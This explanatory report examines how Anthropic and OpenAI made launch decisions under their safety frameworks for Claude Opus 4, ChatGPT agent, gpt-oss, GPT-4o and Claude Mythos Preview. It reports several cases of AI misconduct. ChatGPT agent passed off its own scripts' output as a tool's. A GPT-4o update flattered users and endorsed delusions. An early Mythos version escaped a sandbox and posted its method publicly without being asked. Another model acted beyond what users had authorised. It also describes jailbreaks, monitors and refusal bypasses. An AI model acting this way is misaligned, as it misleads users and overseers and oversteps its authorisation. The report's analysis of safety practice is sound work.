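The main new protection was a set of classifiers that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic listed prohibited, acceptable and ambiguous uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. In Anthropic's own tests, they blocked every harmful biology answer that Opus 4 had given without them. They also made the service somewhat more expensive to run and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

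A second set of monitors checks conversations afterwards. These monitors can be more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live chat, but they can't stop an answer from going out. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the live classifiers fail and to find new jailbreaks. It also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. The first round of this bug bounty, held before launch, tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found ways to fix them. Other contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

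When someone finds a working attack, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and trains the classifiers on them. It aims to do this within days or weeks, depending on the attack's severity. Some biologists have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block, so the company can exempt organisations from some of the blocking after checking their legitimacy, security and record as customers. It still monitors exempt organisations and can turn the classifiers back on.

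The other half of ASL-3 protects the weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifier. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, explain why and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said they were not yet low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that ASL-3 called for.

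Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse at a determined amateur who needs many correct answers in a row. It did not try to prevent misuse unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. On security, it did not promise to resist states that target the company specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or, in a new exclusion, some of its own employees.

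### Two changes before launch

Anthropic changed its policy on May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4. The earlier policy required ASL-3 safeguards to protect the model weights against insiders, and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new policy excluded all sophisticated insiders. A footnote defined this group by access rather than skill, as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Outsiders don't know how many employees that covers.

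The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its public version history. It also said it was still working on protection against more sophisticated insiders, and some of its controls, such as approval by a second person, should make theft harder for them too.

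Greenblatt has the stronger argument, at least on procedure. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an assessment of its security under the old wording, so nobody outside can say that Opus 4 would have failed. But a company confident of meeting a requirement would have had little reason to narrow it a week before it first applied. A more innocent possibility is that staff preparing to certify ASL-3 noticed that Anthropic had promised more than it meant to. In that case, the honest course would have been to explain this prominently and say which employees the company could not yet guard against. Either way, Anthropic changed the standard when it may have conflicted with the launch. The change probably damaged trust more than safety, since rogue employees with access to the weights are much rarer than customers with bad intentions.

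The other complaint concerned Anthropic's 2023 commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since the board of directors must approve each revision.

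Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger ASL-4. One is the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, a threshold Anthropic had added on March 31, less than two months before the launch. But the policy did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic planned to specify later. It also lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that, according to Obsolete, the original promise had included. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to reconsider its thresholds at each new level, and had recorded this in the policy's changelog. Another reader asked whether a precautionary use of ASL-3 counted as reaching it. Perhaps it didn't, read literally, but a promise meant to keep the rules one step ahead of the models does little if the company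 can avoid it by leaving a model's status undecided.

This change is less troubling than the one about insiders. Anthropic tested Opus 4 against the ASL-4 thresholds and found it well short of them, so the missing safeguards would not have protected anyone at this launch. But Anthropic gave poor public notice of the change. Its main web page mentioned the new commitment without saying that it had dropped an old one.

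### Launch and aftermath

Anthropic launched Opus 4 on May 22 at its first developer conference, in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. The company mentioned no change of date when it announced ASL-3, and there is no public sign of one. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic's largest models had been running behind schedule, like those of Google, Meta and OpenAI, but that doesn't show that a safety review caused the delay. Anthropic's early start on ASL-3 is the most likely reason the safeguards did not delay the launch. The safeguards are known to have required extra computing and security staff, and to have wrongly blocked some customers.

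Anthropic said at launch that it was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might return the model to ASL-2 if not. It does not seem to have published an answer. The question soon lost most of its practical importance, because newer models were more capable and Anthropic turned to the next threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for the update that followed Opus 4, list tests to rule out ASL-4 before a few additional ones for ASL-3. A later system card includes a virology uplift trial designed for ASL-4.

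Anthropic also continued to protect models on the assumption that they might be dangerous after it stopped using the ASL-3 label. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic reported that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", a category in the new policy. In May 2025, by contrast, it had released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

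Uncertainty about bioweapons had led Anthropic to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but it responded differently to uncertainty about whether a model could do the work of its own researchers. In February 2026, it said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

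The bioweapon safeguards also had a gap that could be exploited without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and logging of flagged content in contractors' conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of the contractors. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

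## OpenAI in summer 2025: ChatGPT agent and the postponed open-weight model

Two months after Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI launched it on July 17, 2025, with new safeguards against its use in making biological weapons, six days after postponing its open-weight model. OpenAI judged both under its Preparedness Framework, which has two capability thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. Its reviewers had far more options for ChatGPT agent than for the open-weight model.

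### High without proof

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. The company treated the launch as High anyway, for the first time in biology and chemistry, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it worried that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any single one seeming important.

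The improvement was small. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published lab protocols, a version of ChatGPT agent with refusals removed scored higher than the other OpenAI models but lower than the median expert. On virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, concluded that the product performed much like o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released that April.

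ChatGPT agent improved on tasks that depend on searching many sources. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found the agent better than earlier models at identifying ways to cause the most harm with the least effort. But the agent failed the hard virology questions that o3 also failed. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

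Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with an unprotected version. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but found it still gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. OpenAI could have defended either classification on this evidence.

### Safeguards and their tests

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons, and to withhold detailed instructions for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. On deliberately hard examples, the slower check caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to law enforcement.

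Outside testers found serious weaknesses in ChatGPT agent before its launch. Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI fixed all seven and promised to send the institute the updated system for more testing, so the product apparently launched before the institute had finished checking the fixes. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the product for 40 hours and found three attacks that got past some but not all layers of protection. It judged ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

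OpenAI also tested the protected product on people with no biology training. They took one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, using either ChatGPT agent or only search engines and other ordinary resources. On abrin, they averaged 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without it. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9 and 37.8 percent. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. Because the safeguards were on, the scores don't measure how much the model could help without them.

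These tests changed the product, as they should if reviewers are judging risk, but there is no public sign that they changed the launch date. OpenAI mentioned no delay in the system card, and it had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it could choose a cautious classification because its protections were nearly ready. The known drawbacks were for users, since OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block harmless questions.

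*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence and for its extensive outside testing. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models. That August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

### Why publishing the weights leaves fewer options

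Most of ChatGPT agent's protections run on OpenAI's servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without classifiers, monitoring or the risk of a ban, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke access. In July, Altman gave the same reason for delaying the model, in a post reproduced in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

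Reviewers must therefore choose between releasing, holding and cancelling the model, and OpenAI can add only safeguards that are built into the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which others can undo, or leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo.

A High classification therefore has different consequences for the two kinds of product. OpenAI could classify ChatGPT agent as High, switch on the safeguards and launch. If it had classified the open-weight model as High, it would have had to weaken the model or keep it private. This gave OpenAI a strong incentive to conclude that the open-weight model was below the threshold, so the quality of the evidence mattered more.

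### The worst-case study

OpenAI published the model as gpt-oss-120b on August 5, about three weeks late, along with a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. It also released a study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what attackers could do after retraining it. For the study, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested the result.

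OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It wanted to know whether such an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach High, and whether the result would be noticeably more dangerous than any openly available model. It compared the retrained model with o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

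Refusals fell to almost zero. The biology results were mixed.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure and hands-on knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile, below the experts' consensus answers |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median |
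| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Below the 80th percentile |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference | Above the approximate expert score |
| SecureBio's outside tests | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | No comparison reported |

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. It remained below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

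The study also cast doubt on restricting training data, one of the few safeguards that remain in place after a model's weights are published. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. The cuts may have had some effect that the tests missed, but nobody could rely on them to make the model safe.

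OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises its leadership, reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues described the added risk as small but the measurements as noisy. They had limited training data and basic tools, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

### What the outside reviewers could change

Before the release, OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and answered their questions in a one-hour session. OpenAI later said it had asked them to review its methods because repeating the retraining would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added a protocol test that models could not have seen online, updated a virology test and reported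 more clearly when a model had failed because it refused.

OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations. It declined to let models choose the best of several attempts on every test because it expected little improvement. It also declined to compare refusals in open and closed models, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of the tests. The third recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, as an imperfect measure of real lab work. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.

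METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Without the ProtocolQA result, OpenAI would have had a much harder time explaining why o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High. The new protocol test also helped OpenAI's case, because o3 scored below the experts on it.

METR had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of them, while METR counted 8. METR considered one urgent request, for clear criteria for High, only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements, but they did not know what result OpenAI would have considered too dangerous.

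They also had no mandate to object to the release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about testing that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider what might happen if, for example, a biology company with more resources retrained the model heavily and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but it said its conclusions had not changed.

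### Doubts about the comparison

OpenAI had similar doubts about ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss but reached opposite decisions. ChatGPT agent performed much like o3, and OpenAI treated it as High because it might be dangerous. The retrained gpt-oss performed somewhat worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and about the same on SecureBio's, and OpenAI treated it as below High. This can be defended on the grounds that ChatGPT agent was better at searching and that gpt-oss could not read images, which limits its use in a lab. But precaution mattered more for gpt-oss, because OpenAI could still fix ChatGPT agent after launch but could not recall open weights.

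Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's policy change in May, also had doubts about the threshold. Greenblatt saw about a 25 percent chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High. He was still mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release would make people safer overall.

During the review, gpt-oss came to look less risky compared with other open-weight models, although nobody had made it safer. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the review was under way. OpenAI added them in its own follow-up tests and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. However, OpenAI had not retrained its rivals' models, so the study probably underestimated how dangerous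 they could become and exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

Mowshowitz thought one of the biology results looked like a potentially substantial jump, and noted that gpt-oss was much cheaper to run than Kimi K2. He considered OpenAI's two tests, an absolute limit and a comparison with existing models, reasonable if failing them would really have stopped the release. He worried that every developer could publish something slightly better than the last model and call the difference small. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

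Open models have since become much stronger. In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot's own benchmarks generally placed K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that relied only on comparisons with open models could now justify publishing a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

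Even so, OpenAI's testing was unusually thorough for an open-weight release. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for retraining the model, seeking outside advice and disclosing which advice it had rejected. Adler added that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, but had not kept the promise and had then quietly removed it.

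### Doubts about the delay

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, the day Altman announced the delay, and many people suspected that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone. Someone at OpenAI told Interconnects that this was very likely untrue. Gizmodo (2025) reported another rumour, that OpenAI had discovered a major technical problem just before the launch, but nobody confirmed it. OpenAI had moved the date for other reasons before. It had planned to release the model in June, and Altman attributed that delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).

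Safety testing is still the most plausible main reason for the July delay. OpenAI published a detailed study, and METR independently described changes that OpenAI had made at reviewers' request. Meta offered nothing comparable for its delay of Muse. But these documents don't prove that the tests alone caused the delay, and a three-week wait is weak evidence that reviewers could have stopped the release. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below the High capability threshold, so OpenAI's leaders never had to decide whether to launch over its objection.

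Within days of the release, users were complaining that gpt-oss refused too much, while others shared a claimed method of bypassing its refusals. OpenAI had expected people to bypass them, and had based its release decision on a version that hardly refused anything. Mowshowitz, who called the release a huge mistake, was more concerned that rival developers would use the model's answers and visible reasoning to train their own models, a risk he said OpenAI had left out of the model card.

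## GPT-4o, 2024 and 2025: launches that went ahead despite reviewers' doubts

Before the open-weight release, OpenAI twice launched a version of GPT-4o despite doubts from staff who had tested it. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Safety staff wanted more time for tests before the original launch in May 2024, and expert testers thought something was off about an update before it launched in April 2025.

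### Nine days of tests in May 2024

In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it has since revised, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted.

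Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's launch for May 13 to draw attention away from Google's developer conference on May 14. One of their sources said that safety teams had nine days for their tests and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches to allow more testing, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

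The Post reported that testers had compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The testers had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new framework as an afterthought.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised to allow more time in future. It had also held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but Kahn and colleagues reported that the team had not entirely finished or verified the tests by launch day, although it had made a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that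 only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, which is hard to believe because the launch came one day before Google's event.

The same team member described a fallback plan that he had agreed with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed its tests, arranged for human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. The plan is the best evidence that a bad result would have mattered, but OpenAI would have responded by launching a different version on the same date. Amodei, by contrast, let the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet slip to give testers more time.

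OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model low in three areas and borderline medium in persuasion. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots didn't change people's political opinions more than professional writers' articles did overall, but they did in three of twelve comparisons. According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might deserve a high rating for persuasion, which would have barred its release. OpenAI blamed the higher results on a flaw in the later tests.

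METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after its text version was public, so they could not have affected that launch. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which fits the safety team's preliminary view.

Safety staff therefore lost an argument about time, but the press accounts don't show that anyone had found GPT-4o too dangerous to release. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, may be a stronger example of staff being overruled. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff considered o1 unreliable and not safe enough, and that many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready. The source said OpenAI overruled them because Altman wanted to impress investors. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee answered that the company had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely.

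The Post's report led five senators to demand details of OpenAI's safety practices, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024). In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that Altman moved up the launch deadline to compete with Google and "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time to test the model by attacking it, according to Tech Policy Press.

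In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, the plaintiffs said they expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release itself, which would go further than what the newspapers reported. If they do, the 2024 launch will become a much clearer case of a weak veto. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over another user's death, repeats the claim about Altman and accuses him of compressing months of testing into a week. It also quotes an employee's remark about the launch party, which the Post had published two years earlier. Neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had originally planned months of tests.

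### The update that flattered users

In 2025, the testers' doubts were about the model's behaviour. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o, each combining many small changes to its training. The update it finished rolling out on April 25 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. In a post quoted by Obsolete, an OpenAI employee boasted that the company had never updated its main 4o line faster.

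OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update probably became sycophantic. During part of the training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

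The update did well in most of OpenAI's review. It generally looked good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no real users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that they were also more likely to return every day.

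OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that the new version "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, none explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more damaging account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

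Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But the Times's account would mean that reviewers had identified the exact fault before launch and failed to stop the release, while OpenAI's would mean that its leaders had only a vague complaint to weigh against favourable results.

OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". It didn't say who made the decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

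### Why the numbers won

No rule let the testers' doubts block the launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking help to cause harm. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception and invented facts mainly to measure its progress. It had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so different from those the company wanted.

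The A/B test was bad at catching flattery. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT, but it had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. Flattery that raised the model's score in training would probably raise it again in the test, so OpenAI could mistake the fault for an improvement. The experts were useful because they could object to answers that users enjoyed.

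OpenAI already had a reason not to treat higher usage as a sign that a new version was better for people. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more.

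This looks like both poor judgment and a review process with little power to stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders considered the doubts but underestimated the risk. The testers had to persuade people who already had good metrics, and they had no failed test to point to. OpenAI may also have been more willing to take the risk because it could withdraw a ChatGPT update within days.

### Rollback

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people used the faulty update even in the few days it was live.

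Some of the flattery was comic, as when ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more serious cases, in which users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed delusions and praised someone for stopping medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could fuel anger and encourage impulsive acts.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the model would lose gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had again put measured improvements ahead of a fault that was harder to measure, this time after publicly admitting the fault. It didn't release a less flattering default model until GPT-5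 in August.

The injury caused by the April update is harder to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They don't attribute these cases to the few days when the update was live. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the release, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), and the death in the Carrier case came in July, after the rollback. Both lawsuits are therefore stronger as complaints about GPT-4o in general than about this update.

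### A fault outside the framework

Safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, not flattery. OpenAI's caution over ChatGPT agent in July 2025 suggests it might have treated a comparable doubt about bioweapons very differently. The 2024 tests did concern catastrophic risks, but the known dispute was about how much time was allowed for them. Neither launch is a known case of OpenAI overruling a reviewer who had found a catastrophic risk.

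The nearest category in the framework was persuasion, which OpenAI had downgraded only days before the flattery update. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because it is difficult to test before launch. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped the update, because the 2024 tests had measured changes in political opinion, and a chatbot can flatter someone without changing their politics.

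### The promise to block launches over behaviour

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, and it listed hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality. It said it would act on indirect measurements or expert impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

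On paper, this rule fixes the problem the testers had run into. But OpenAI did not say who could invoke it, how serious an objection had to be, or whether the company would tell the public when it blocked a launch. Managers can still hear that a model feels wrong and decide that the concern isn't strong enough to stop the release.

The clearest later candidate for a blocked launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI refused to release in September 2026 because the model acted beyond what users had authorised. GPT-5 is weaker evidence. It was less flattering and pushed back against delusions, which suggests that OpenAI was giving behaviour more weight, but OpenAI did release it.

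In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

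## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026: withheld from the public, then sold in a restricted form

OpenAI's safety framework didn't cover GPT-4o's flattery, and the company released the update. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at finding software flaws and using them to break into computers, although Anthropic's framework didn't require it to act on that danger. Two months later, Anthropic began selling a similar model, Claude Fable 5, with strict safeguards. It withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch in response to a US government order and brought it back on July 1.

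### What the tests found

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. Training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review before internal use of a model.

Early versions occasionally misbehaved. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic judged the finished model its best-behaved yet by almost every measure. It also thought the model probably posed more risk from misbehaviour than any it had released, because people would trust it with more and its rare failures could do more damage. But it withheld the model largely because of what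 attackers might do with it.

With little human guidance, Mythos Preview could find zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could often write working code to exploit them too. Older tests had become too easy, and the model solved all 35 challenges in one of them on every attempt. In a harder test, Anthropic gave models a set of crashes from an outdated version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into an attack that would run their own code. Mythos Preview did this with four bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, did it with one, and not reliably. Anthropic had left out some of the browser's defences, so a real attack would have been harder.

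The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, though it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

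Those results understated the danger because AISI had tested an early version. AISI later tested a newer version, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies as the one Anthropic's partners received. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which involved computers that control industrial equipment.

| Model | Finished the company network attack | Finished the industrial attack |
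|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

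### A choice outside the policy

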